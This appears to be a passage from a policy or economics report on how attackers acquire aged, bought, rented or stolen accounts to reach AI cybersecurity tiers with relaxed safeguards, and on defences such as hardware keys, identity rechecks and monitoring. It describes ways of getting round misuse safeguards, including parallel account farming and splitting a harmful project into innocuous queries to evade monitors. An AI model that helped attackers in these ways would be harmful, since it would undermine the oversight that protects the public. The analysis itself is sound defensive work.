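Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested what happens when sellers can erase their ratings, in an experiment with 288 students in Bonn. A buyer received ten points and could send some to a seller. The experimenter tripled whatever the buyer sent, and the seller chose how much to return. Buyers then rated sellers. In one version sellers kept their ratings throughout, and in another they could erase them and appear as newcomers. Real newcomers joined from time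 to time, so buyers couldn't tell them from sellers who had erased their ratings.

Buyers sent 7.04 points on average when ratings were permanent, 6.00 when sellers could erase them, and 5.16 when there were no ratings. The drop from 7.04 to 6.00 is on the edge of statistical significance, since Wibral ran only eight sessions of each version. The drop was largest for sellers without any ratings, who received about 1.8 points less when they might have erased earlier ratings.

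Some sellers in the experiment behaved like patient attackers. They kept a name for several rounds, gave the early buyers a profit, left the last buyer with a loss, and then erased their ratings. Opportunistic sellers earned more than honest ones when they could erase their ratings, but not when ratings were permanent.

### Charging a fee instead

A service could charge newcomers a fee instead of making them wait. The fee itself wastes nothing, because the money only changes hands, but Friedman and Resnick point out that people value money differently. Suppose members earn ten points over a lifetime, a cheat gains one extra point, and a given sum matters 100 times as much to poor members as to rich ones. To deter a rich cheat, the fee must be worth one point to a rich member. The same fee is worth 100 points to a poor member, who would never join because membership earns only ten.

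*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) makes a similar argument about systems that rate accounts by their social connections. A connection that costs enough to deter casual attackers shuts out people who can't afford it, but if most people can afford it, a wealthy attacker will treat the price as a "cost of doing business".

Rich attackers can avoid a waiting period if they can buy accounts that somebody else has aged. Waiting seems fairer when accounts can't be bought, since everyone then has to wait the same amount of time regardless of wealth.

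### One person, many accounts

In Friedman and Resnick's model, each person uses one name at a time. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied a computer network where strangers share out work and one party can use many names at once. He proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that are unrealistic in a large network.

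His argument starts with how two strangers could prove they are different people if nobody vouches for them. They have to do something together that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. If the network tests them at different times, one person can pass under one name, then use the same computer to pass under another, and repeat this without limit.

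Waiting is an especially poor test of this kind because it uses up nothing, so a farmer can age a thousand accounts in the same year it takes to age one.

An AI company can act as the central authority that Douceur's network lacked, but only if it checks who is behind each account. If it asks only for a phone number, it relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers one person can get. Douceur warns that designers often rely on such outside authorities without noticing, and that an unrelated change can then weaken their systems.

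Letting users vouch for one another does not solve the problem either. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no "symmetric" reputation score (one that treats every account by the same rule) is immune to fake accounts. Some asymmetric scores are immune, such as those that measure trust outward from a chosen starting point, but a service that used one would first have to decide whom to trust.

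### The cost of one aged account

An account farmer pays to create each account and to maintain it. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, argue that most defences charge only for creation, although services give influence to accounts that stay active. The longer a farmer keeps an account, the less the creation price matters. A creation price of 30 cents works out to 2.5 cents a month over one year and less than a cent a month over three.

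The service bans many accounts during the wait, and the farmer has to recover their cost from the rest. Let *a* be the price of creating an account, *c* its monthly upkeep, *h* the chance each month that the service bans it, and *T* the number of months the farmer must wait.

An account survives all *T* months with probability (1 − h)^T. The farmer pays upkeep for the first month on every account, for the second month on the share 1 − h that is still open, for the third on the share (1 − h)^2, and so on. These shares add up to (1 − (1 − h)^T)/h payments for each account started. Adding the creation price and dividing by the survival probability gives the average cost of one aged account:

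cost = (a + c × (1 − (1 − h)^T)/h) / (1 − h)^T

Suppose an account costs $0.30 to create, the service bans 5 percent of the farmer's accounts each month, and the wait is 12 months. About 54 percent of the accounts survive, and the farmer makes an average of 9.19 monthly upkeep payments per account created. If a free account costs 10 cents a month to keep active, each surviving account costs ($0.30 + $0.92)/0.54, or about $2.26. If the account needs a $20 monthly subscription, each surviving account costs ($0.30 + $183.86)/0.54, or about $341.

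The table uses the same invented inputs for other waiting periods.

| Wait | Accounts started per survivor | Cost with 10 cents of upkeep | Cost with a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | $0.68 | $67 |
| 12 months | 1.9 | $2.26 | $341 |
| 24 months | 3.4 | $5.88 | $971 |
| 36 months | 6.3 | $12.58 | $2,137 |

The farmer's cost grows faster than the waiting period, because each extra month adds upkeep and some accounts the farmer has already paid for are lost. Still, the monthly cost of upkeep matters far more than the length of the wait. Keeping a free account for three years costs the farmer less than one month's subscription.

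The formula assumes a constant risk of a ban, but services probably catch most farmed accounts early. If the service banned the same 46 percent of accounts all at the end of the first month, the farmer would stop paying for them sooner, and a surviving subscription account would cost $258 instead of $341. The formula also gives an average, but bans can come in waves, as when Twitter suspended most of the merchants' stock in 2013. A farmer with a thousand similar accounts could lose them all in a day.

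### Raising the upkeep

Requiring every account to prove itself each month would make accounts more expensive to maintain, but Maleki and colleagues describe three ways this can fail. The farmer may reuse something bought once, such as a phone number, or share one resource among many accounts. The proof may also take almost no computation. In their tests, one processor core could sign in for about 80,000 identities every two seconds.

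Their own solution gives each identity a separate calculation that more computers can't speed up, with the same deadline for everyone. Keeping a million identities active would take about 143,000 processor cores running at once. But the computing for a single identity could cost less than a cent a month. In the example above, an extra cent would raise the cost of a free aged account by about 17 cents.

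*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) instead proposes requiring each account to pass a fresh, timed task that only a person can do, so an attacker's labour costs would grow in proportion to the number of accounts. If the task took five minutes a month and labour cost $12 an hour, upkeep would be $1 a month and an aged account would cost about $18. A million honest users would also spend more than 83,000 hours a month in total on the tasks, while an attacker with one account would spend an hour a year.

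A monthly subscription charges for each account separately, so it avoids the three failures. But the company earns revenue from the farmer's subscriptions, so it has less reason to look closely at those accounts.

### More bans, more fake accounts

A service could ban more accounts instead of lengthening the wait. In the example, raising the monthly ban rate from 5 to 10 percent increases the cost of an aged subscription account from $341 to $509, and a farmer has to start 3.5 accounts for each survivor instead of 1.9. If buyers still want the same number of aged accounts, the service will see far more fake registrations and more bans after it improves its defences, so neither count shows whether the defence is working.

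Huang and Liu (2025), in *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts*, found another way that stricter policing can increase the number of fake accounts. In their model, a social media influencer has either high or low quality, and some followers judge quality only by follower count. A low-quality influencer can buy fake followers to match the count of a high-quality one. Economists call this pooling, because the follower count no longer separates the two types.

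Policing raises the price of fake followers, but its extra checks also annoy real users. The low-quality influencer loses more real followers than the good one, so it has to buy more fakes to close the wider gap. With still more policing, imitating the good influencer becomes too expensive, though the good influencer may still buy fake followers to keep it that way. Both stop buying only when policing is strict enough.

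An aged account is the same kind of signal, and it separates honest users from attackers only if the wait costs attackers more than the privilege is worth to them. An honest subscriber, who would have kept the account anyway, pays nothing extra for the signal. An attacker who values the privilege at $200 would not pay $341 for an aged account, but one who values it at $5,000 would, and the company would see the same good record it sees for an honest subscriber.

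Huang and Liu also found that a platform interested only in profit would not police fakes, because pooling brings in more advertising revenue. The influencers in their model want an audience, which a private AI account doesn't have, so the result applies only partly to AI access.

### Income while the account ages

The calculation so far assumes that the farmer earns nothing until the wait is over. But an account can bring in income while it ages, which reduces its net upkeep. If an account with a $20 monthly subscription earns $10 a month, its net upkeep is $10 a month, and the cost of an aged account falls from $341 to $171. If each account earns $20.03 a month for as long as it stays open, the income covers all the farmer's costs, including those of accounts the service bans during the wait.

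That amount is plausible. Three people sharing a subscription at $7 each would pay a total of $21 a month. The farmer would make a small profit during the year and still have the aged account at the end.

Shared accounts are also easier to detect. Suppose sharing brings in $10 a month but doubles the monthly ban rate to 10 percent. The aged account then costs $255, more than $171 but still less than $341. Detecting shared accounts therefore helps the waiting period deter attackers, as well as protecting the company's revenue.

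Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI subscription and gets $20 of value from it in ordinary work ages the account at no extra cost, without breaking any rules. The formula applies to a farmer who produces accounts for sale, but the wait may cost nothing for an attacker who has one account and an everyday use for it.

### Thieves don't wait

A longer wait raises a farmer's costs, but it doesn't change a thief's cost of taking a given account, because the password is no harder to steal. The wait also makes aged accounts scarcer, and a company that requires a longer record will probably allow users more in return. Both changes make an aged account more valuable to farmers and thieves.

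Theft also limits how far a waiting period can push up the price. The careful thief described earlier, who spends $5 on each target and succeeds with one in five, spends $25 for each stolen account. With the inputs in the table, a farmed subscription account costs about $21 after one month and $44 after two, so a stolen account is cheaper by the second month. A farmed free account takes four years to reach $25. Once farming costs more than theft, a longer wait hardly raises the price for attackers, but it still adds to the burden on honest newcomers.

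A longer wait does raise the cost for a thief who cannot choose victims. If half of all accounts are old enough, a thief who picks at random has to steal two, on average, to get one that qualifies, which brings the cost to $50. The added cost disappears if the thief can tell which accounts are old, and it shrinks as the service ages and more ordinary users pass the limit.

A longer wait doesn't raise the costs of owners who sell their own accounts either, because the wait is already behind them.

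### Why old data mislead

Before loosening safeguards for established users, a company would look at how those users have behaved. Suppose 100 of its 1,000,000 established users, or one in 10,000, are malicious. The company decides that the risk is acceptable and gives all established users a new privilege.

The privilege gives attackers a reason to want established accounts, and 900 of these accounts pass to buyers or thieves. There are still 1,000,000 established accounts, but 1,000 are now in malicious hands, so the risk has risen tenfold to one in 1,000. The company could not have seen this in its earlier data, because the 900 accounts belonged to honest people when it collected that data. More years of data from before the launch would only have given it a more precise estimate of the old risk.

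The launch also narrows the gap in risk between new and established accounts. Suppose one new account in 500 is malicious, and new accounts are 20 times as risky as established ones before the launch but only twice as risky afterwards. The gap narrows further if some attackers buy old accounts instead of opening new ones. A rule based on account history can therefore reduce the difference in risk that justified it.

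The decision to grant the privilege may change. Before the launch there were about 10,000 honest users for each malicious one, so the privilege was worth granting unless a malicious user did more than 10,000 times as much harm as an honest user gained. Now there are about 1,000. If the privilege saves each honest user a dollar's worth of trouble and each malicious user does $5,000 of harm, it was worth granting before the launch but isn't now.

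The 900 is an invented number. The true number could be close to zero for a privilege that few attackers want, but it could also be much larger. On Steam, complaints about theft rose about twentyfold after trading made accounts more valuable. A company would learn more by estimating what its established accounts could sell for after the launch than by studying how their owners behaved before it.

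A small trial may not reveal the problem either, because the trade might start only once the privilege was common enough to advertise.

### One answer may be enough

Waiting periods have a better chance against spam. A spammer earns only a little from each account and constantly has to replace lost ones. At the illustrative prices, 1,000 aged accounts would cost $2,260 if they were free accounts and $341,000 if they needed subscriptions. Paying the higher amount would probably bankrupt most spammers. A platform can also delete spam, which cuts off the income from it.

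Someone who wants one dangerous answer from an AI model may need only one account, and closing that account afterwards doesn't take back the answer. The attacker pays the $341 only once, and probably pays less. If ordinary use keeps the monthly risk of a ban at 1 percent, the cost falls to $257.

The dues in Friedman and Resnick's model don't deter this person either. They work because a cheat who comes back has to start again, which is worse than staying honest, but an attacker who already has the answer has no reason to come back.

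*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might calculate whether its safeguards deter attackers. Testers try to get harmful answers from the model, and the company records how long it takes them. When the company would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks. The result shows how much longer a harmful project takes with the safeguards in place.

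The attacker in the example has little expertise and less than $30,000. An aged subscription account would use little more than 1 percent of a budget that size. The time added by a waiting period is also hard to interpret, because an attacker who waits a year may spend only a few hours on the account and can work on the rest of the project in the meantime.

Clymer and colleagues define a serious attempt as one that takes more than two weeks, and say that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. For longer projects, a waiting period can make monitoring much more effective. The 100-answer project described earlier would use up about six accounts. If the attacker opened a new account only after each ban, a 12-month wait would make the project take about six years.

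An attacker who planned ahead would start about 11 accounts on the same day, at a total cost of about $2,000, and expect six to survive the year. The waiting period would then delay the project by one year instead of six, although the attacker would also have to hide that one person controlled all the accounts. A waiting period therefore works better when the company limits how many accounts each person can have.

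A waiting period stops some people. Someone acting in anger may have calmed down a month later, and someone with a deadline may miss it. Others will never learn that they could have bought an old account. There is no good estimate of how many would-be attackers belong to these groups. For people acting on impulse, the first few weeks probably provide most of the deterrence, but every month after that still delays honest newcomers with urgent questions.

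## Which defences keep trust tied to the person who earned it?

A waiting period makes an account slower to build, but it doesn't stop the owner from later transferring it to someone else. Hardware security keys are the best defence against thieves, and repeating the identity check is the best defence against buyers. No technical defence reliably stops owners who rent out their accounts and stay available to help the renter.

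The table rates nine defences against the four routes. The ratings are judgements based on how each defence works, because companies have published almost no test results for AI accounts.

| Defence | Buying | Farming | Renting | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key, no password recovery | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong, except against stolen sessions |
| API keys that expire within days | Weak | None | Weak | Strong against old leaks |
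| Repeated identity check with a live photo | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| Detecting a change of habits | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Trust that fades or resets | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Delay before privileges start | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Privileges switched on per request | None | None | None | Moderate |
| Limits on seats | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
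| Monitoring at every tier | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

### Hardware keys

A hardware security key holds a secret that never leaves the device. At sign-in, the key uses this secret to answer a challenge from the website. It works only with the website where the owner registered it, so a fake sign-in page gets nothing that a thief could use on the real one. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, says thieves can't copy the secret remotely.

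OpenAI's rule for verified defenders relies on a setting called Advanced Account Security. It turns off passwords and the sign-in codes that OpenAI sends by email or text, and requires two stronger sign-in methods. Individual Daybreak members must use a physical key for at least one of these. A passkey, a similar credential, doesn't count if it's stored on a phone or in a password manager.

The setting also restricts account recovery, which thieves often exploit when they can't get past the sign-in page. Someone who controls a victim's email, as the intruders at Minkoff's agency did, can often reset the victim's other passwords. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the setting disables recovery by email and text message, and OpenAI Support can't restore access. Owners who lose their keys need a recovery key they saved in advance, and OpenAI unlocks the account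 48 hours after they enter it.

OpenAI introduced the requirement in stages. In April 2026, it announced that individual members using its most permissive cybersecurity models would need the setting from 1 June. Software passkeys were enough at that point. In July, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that all individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced on 1 September that the rule had taken effect, but OpenAI's current guide gives existing members until 1 October. The September date may have applied only to new members, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

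The best figures on how well such methods work are old. Google's *New research* (2019) describes a year-long study, run with two American universities, of the extra checks Google makes when a sign-in looks suspicious. A code texted to the user's phone blocked every automated attack, 96 percent of bulk phishing and 76 percent of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's own device blocked 99 percent of bulk phishing and 90 percent of targeted attacks. Questions such as where the user last signed in sometimes stopped as little as 10 percent of phishing, because a phisher can put the same question on a fake page.

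Google reported that none of the users who signed in only with security keys fell for targeted phishing. It did not say how many there were, and they were probably more careful than average, so this does not prove that keys never fail. Codes and prompts probably work less well now, since the criminals behind the fake AI advertising products in 2026 captured both while victims were signing in. The result for keys should have aged better because keys don't rely on the user to spot a fake page.

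Google also found criminals who would try to break into a chosen account for about $750, sometimes working at it for more than a month. In the earlier example, a farmed, year-old subscription account cost $341, less than half as much, so someone who only needed an old account would do better to farm one. But waiting alone doesn't get an account into an approved tier, and a serious attacker might easily pay $750 for one that is already there. Strong sign-in therefore matters most for accounts whose value comes from approval.

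A thief who copies a session token after sign-in does not need the key. Advanced Account Security limits the damage by shortening sessions and emailing the owner about each login.

Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the rule disrupts criminals who create and resell compromised accounts. Yubico profits from the rule, but the argument is sound for stolen accounts, since a thief would need the victim's physical key. It is much weaker for accounts sold by their owners, who can include the key in the sale. When a member registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information about the key's model, which shows that the hardware is genuine but not who is holding it.

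### Credentials for programs

Many security teams use programs that send requests to a model day and night, and a program can't tap a physical key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* explains that requiring the key for every request would prevent full automation and might lock a team out in an emergency, while requiring it only at the start would leave the session open to theft afterwards.

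Anthropic addresses this by shortening the life of the credentials that programs use. Members of Defense Access must attest that they use a second factor at sign-in and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require them to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and its developer console will stop accepting API keys for that tier. For the two higher tiers, API keys must already be turned off there. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, which lets a program prove its identity and receive a short-lived credential.

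If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, the key will work for another three and a half days on average. The criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys would mostly have found expired ones, and a reseller who promised a month's use would need about five keys in a row. But the thieves who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours would have finished long before a key expired. A thief who still controls the victim's computer can also steal the next key, and an owner who rents out access can hand it over.

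Other controls limit where a stolen credential works. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, companies must use single sign-on for Daybreak Red, so employees sign in through their employer's own system. The employer can then cut off a departing employee by closing one login instead of several. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key should fail from any other address.

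Companies attest to many of these controls themselves, so a careless or dishonest company could overstate what it does. Anthropic's console enforces some of the rules directly by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply.

### Checking identity again

An initial identity check links a person to an account, and a hardware key protects later sign-ins. Neither shows that the person holding the key a year later is the one who passed the check, but a second identity check could.

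OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to verify people. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the photo ID and selfie usually take less than five minutes. If the company compared a new selfie with the original one, most buyers and thieves would fail. A renter would fail alone but could get the owner to take the selfie.

Neither company's published guide sets a schedule for repeating the check. OpenAI repeats it after certain events, such as when a member's security settings no longer qualify. If accounts are sold at random times, a yearly check would find the buyer six months after the sale on average, and a quarterly check after about six weeks.

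More frequent checks also lock out more honest members. If 2 percent of them failed each check because of an expired passport or a software fault, a yearly check would lock out 2 percent a year, and a quarterly check would lock out nearly 8 percent. Letting people try again would reduce both figures.

Rechecking a member's identity only when they make an unusually dangerous request would affect fewer people, and it would happen when identity matters most. But an owner can pass the check and then let someone else use the account. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies could also capture the sessions of real people as they verified themselves. There are no published figures on how many sold or stolen AI accounts a repeated check would catch.

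### Noticing a new owner

A service can check for signs of a new user without asking the account's owner to do anything. The simplest signs come from the device. *AdaptAuth* (2025) proposes recording when a device first appeared and how many times it has signed in successfully, and treating a sudden change of keyboard layout, such as from Bangla to Russian, as suspicious. These signals are available immediately, but a thief working through the victim's own computer would not trigger them, while a legitimate owner who moves abroad or buys a new laptop might.

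Habits are harder to fake than a location but take longer to measure. In *Detecting Changed-Hands Online Review Accounts*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared each account's earlier reviews with its later ones, using features such as sentence length, word choice and punctuation, and looked for a point where the similarity dropped. They had no confirmed cases of sold accounts, so they simulated them by joining the reviews of two different people, and mixed these with an equal number of unchanged accounts.

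On hotel reviews from Yelp, the method caught 77 percent of the joined accounts and, judging by its error figures, wrongly flagged about 12 percent of the unchanged ones. On Amazon reviews, which cover many kinds of product, it caught 73 percent and wrongly flagged about 21 percent. People who write about many subjects seem harder to tell apart, which is a problem for AI services because their users ask about many subjects. The test may also have been too easy, since none of the reviewers was trying to sound like somebody else.

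Lee and Kim (2026), in *You Are Not My Teammate*, looked for shared and boosted accounts in the online game *League of Legends*. They compared each player's last five matches with the 20 before them, using measures such as which characters the player chose and how often they joined fights. Their method flagged 15 of 100 ordinary accounts. They did not know how many of the 100 had been shared, so some or all of the 15 could be false alarms.

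Lee and Kim also asked ten account owners to change their playing style on purpose, and the method flagged eight. But nobody else played on those accounts, so the test shows only that the method can detect a deliberate change of style. They warn that it would work poorly against long-term sharing, because the new player's matches soon become part of the record used for comparison.

Unusually steady behaviour can be suspicious too. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) turned Twitter accounts' actions into strings of symbols and measured how much each stretch differed from what came before. Genuine users tended to change moderately over time, while automated accounts either hardly changed or changed drastically. Accounts in the same propaganda campaign changed in similar ways.

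These patterns might help find farmed accounts, which software may operate in the same way for months. They could also expose an account that suddenly becomes busy after a long silence. But the researchers trained their system to find bots and coordinated campaigns, not account sales, and they acknowledge that real people change too. On an AI service, many honest customers also send requests through software agents, which could make their behaviour look automated.

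False alarms are the main problem with using these methods on every account. If 300 accounts in a million had changed hands, a method that performed as well as Fei and colleagues' did on Yelp would find 231 of them and wrongly flag about 120,000 others, so about one alert in 500 would be correct.

The same method would be more useful within a small tier. If 100 of 10,000 members had sold their accounts, it would find 77 of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 other members, so about one alert in 17 would be correct. Five-minute identity checks for everyone flagged would take members about 106 hours, which seems reasonable for a tier that allows dangerous work. Banning everyone flagged would remove far more honest members than dishonest ones.

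Analysing habits also takes time. Fei and colleagues had at least ten reviews from the second writer of each joined account, and Lee and Kim needed five matches, but a new owner's first question to an AI model could be the dangerous one. The method would therefore help more against long projects and rented accounts than against a single request.

### Trust that fades or resets

A service could also let privileges lapse when an account goes unused for several months. Owners who have lost interest in an account are unlikely to notice a break-in, so this would remove privileges from many of the accounts that are easiest to steal. Active users would not be affected.

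The rule would do less to stop farmers, who can keep accounts active with software. With the earlier example's figures, a free account left idle for a year would cost a farmer about 56 cents, and 10 cents of activity a month would raise this to $2.26, which is still trivial. Someone returning from parental leave or a long illness would need a quick way to regain their privileges, such as a new identity check.

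If a service reset trust whenever an account's sign-in details changed, a buyer would have to choose between losing the account's good record and trusting the seller not to log back in. Buyers normally want to change the password to lock the seller out, and with good reason, since someone logged back into 10 percent of the Twitter accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought.

But people also change passwords after a data breach, as they should, and a permanent reset would punish them for it. Suspending privileges until the owner passes an identity check would have much the same effect on a buyer and harm an honest owner much less.

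OpenAI applies a strict version of this rule to individual Daybreak members, who can lose their approval if they switch off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. Restoring the settings isn't enough to regain access. They must pass the identity check again and have OpenAI review their application, and approval is not guaranteed. Starting account recovery with a recovery key does not by itself remove the tier.

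This rule ties approval to a secure account, so a thief who switched back to password sign-in would probably lose the privileges that made the account attractive. It doesn't apply to sellers who hand over a working key. There seems to be no published test of letting trust fade or resetting it on AI accounts.

### Delays and switches

A delay gives the real owner time to notice a theft. Valve found that three days was too short on Steam, so OpenAI's 48-hour recovery wait may also be too short for some owners, although the login emails should help.

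An AI service can't take back an answer the way Valve could cancel a trade, so any delay must come before the answer. For example, the service could suspend a tier's privileges for several days whenever someone adds a new hardware key. This would give theft victims who read their email time to object. It wouldn't stop a sale, because the seller would have no reason to object and the buyer could wait.

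OpenAI also makes approved users switch Daybreak on when they need it. In Codex, its coding tool, they turn on a setting before sending a request. API requests get the standard safeguards unless they specify the Daybreak setting. In a company, an owner must enable the tier for a project before that project's credentials can use it.

A thief who finds a key from another part of the company therefore doesn't get the looser safeguards, but one who steals an approved member's session might still be able to turn the setting on. OpenAI could reduce this risk by requiring members to tap their hardware key when they switch Daybreak on and every few hours during long jobs. This would interrupt automated work, but much less often than requiring a tap for each request.

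When users have to switch privileges on for each request, the company also gets a list of the requests that used them, which should make monitoring easier. This doesn't prevent owners from renting or selling their accounts, because the new user can operate the switch just as the owner did.

### Seats, colleagues and customers

Limits on the number of users stop a company from turning one approval into access for hundreds of strangers. Anthropic counts every administrator towards the limits on its two higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the tier's access until it is back within the limit, which gives employees a reason to notice extra users.

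If the 75-user limit on Red Team Access were the only rule, a firm of ten testers could rent out its 65 spare seats. Anthropic therefore lets organisations add only people from the team named in their application. It also requires background checks, accounts on the organisation's own domain and devices the organisation controls. A renter would need a company device and a colleague's identity as well as a login. The background check is one of the few rules aimed at dishonest insiders rather than outside thieves.

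Defense Access has no default limit on users. On Anthropic's Team plan, it applies to everyone in the organisation, so at a small firm with one security analyst, the sales staff get the same looser safeguards as the analyst. Those extra accounts don't help the firm's security work, and they give thieves more people to target. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can limit the tier to particular roles.

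Honest firms sometimes have good reasons to use their access tier on someone else's behalf. OpenAI bans both reselling access and passing it on to third parties, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Anthropic has a separate approval for security firms whose staff use Claude for clients. The client receives finished work that the firm has reviewed, and never sends requests to the model or sees its direct output.

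This gives firms a legitimate alternative to lending out a login and Anthropic a record of who is providing the service. It would not stop a member from secretly passing on a criminal's questions. To prevent that, Anthropic has to look at the requests themselves.

### Monitoring at every tier

Monitoring helps against all four routes because it looks at what an account does, regardless of who is using it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes using it alongside vetting, and possibly restricting anyone who often triggers the monitors. If someone rented a security tester's account and asked about viruses that infect people, those requests would stand out even if every sign-in looked normal.

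A company that keeps little data may miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, because it may need to see many of them together to notice the project. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Members of its Cyber Verification Program must also let it retain data, although organisations with an exemption are not required to do so for internal work.

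Data retention is a serious problem for security firms because their requests may describe a client's unfixed flaws. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes a possible compromise called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some customers' prompts or the model's replies, and its earlier safety checks for these customers examined each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff, and sends the company only a narrow warning signal.

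OpenAI announced this in August 2026 and now generally requires it for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero data retention. It has not published how much misuse the system catches or how many false alarms it raises. Warnings may also be hard to investigate without the underlying conversation, since a reviewer can't see whether the user was an attacker or a tester doing authorised work.

If one answer is enough to do harm, monitoring must block the request before the model replies, which means applying some of the filters that the tier was meant to relax. Anthropic's rules for every tier prohibit mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service, however well the company has verified the user.

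### What honest users pay

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum show how these defences can go wrong. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user described losing access without warning in August, apparently because of the verification error mentioned earlier. They said they applied again on Support's advice, but the new application failed, and Support said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the result. Two other people in the thread reported similar problems.

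At the time, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals of a failed verification. Its current guide says the system may offer another attempt, but Support still can't override a decision. Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and provides a form to contact staff if every attempt fails.

*Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes another user, who had been approved since April but couldn't turn on Advanced Account Security for an account with a work email address. Support suggested using a personal address, so the user opened a new account, which failed verification. The security rule was meant to keep approval with the person who earned it, but it separated this user from the approved account.

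These anecdotes come from people with a reason to complain, so they don't reflect members whose renewal went smoothly. OpenAI may also have had undisclosed grounds for refusing the people who complained. Google's 2019 research gives a better idea of how often ordinary people struggle with extra checks. In one experiment, 38 percent of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it, and 34 percent couldn't remember their secondary email address.

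With hardware keys, members also risk losing their accounts permanently if they lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys. Forrester notes that keys are unavailable in some countries and can be difficult for people with limited dexterity or vision to use. In September, Yubico extended its discounted pair of keys for OpenAI users to ten more countries, and OpenAI accepts most certified keys from other makers. But OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

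Identity checks exclude people without the right documents. Anthropic accepts physical photo IDs from most countries but refuses digital ones, photocopies and temporary paper IDs. A refugee or someone waiting for a replacement passport might therefore be unable to prove who they are. Requiring everyone to reverify every few months would make things harder for them, even if they passed the first time.

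Identity checks also put users' privacy at risk. Persona, rather than Anthropic, holds the ID images and selfies that Anthropic's users submit, though Anthropic's staff can view them there when necessary. OpenAI uses Persona too, so a breach at Persona could expose people from both firms' programmes. Thieves with a list of verified security professionals would also know whose accounts to attack. Searching private conversations for signs of a new owner would be even more intrusive, because a change in someone's writing could reflect illness or distress.

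Delays harm people with urgent work. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is fairly quick, but its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and those reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that access while they wait for a decision on a higher one. A hospital hit by a cyberattack on a Saturday could still use an ordinary model to sort through alerts or fix known flaws, but it might need the looser safeguards to analyse the malicious software. An AI company could offer the hospital a few hours of closely monitored access, but it would need a fast way to confirm that the request came from the hospital and not from the attackers.
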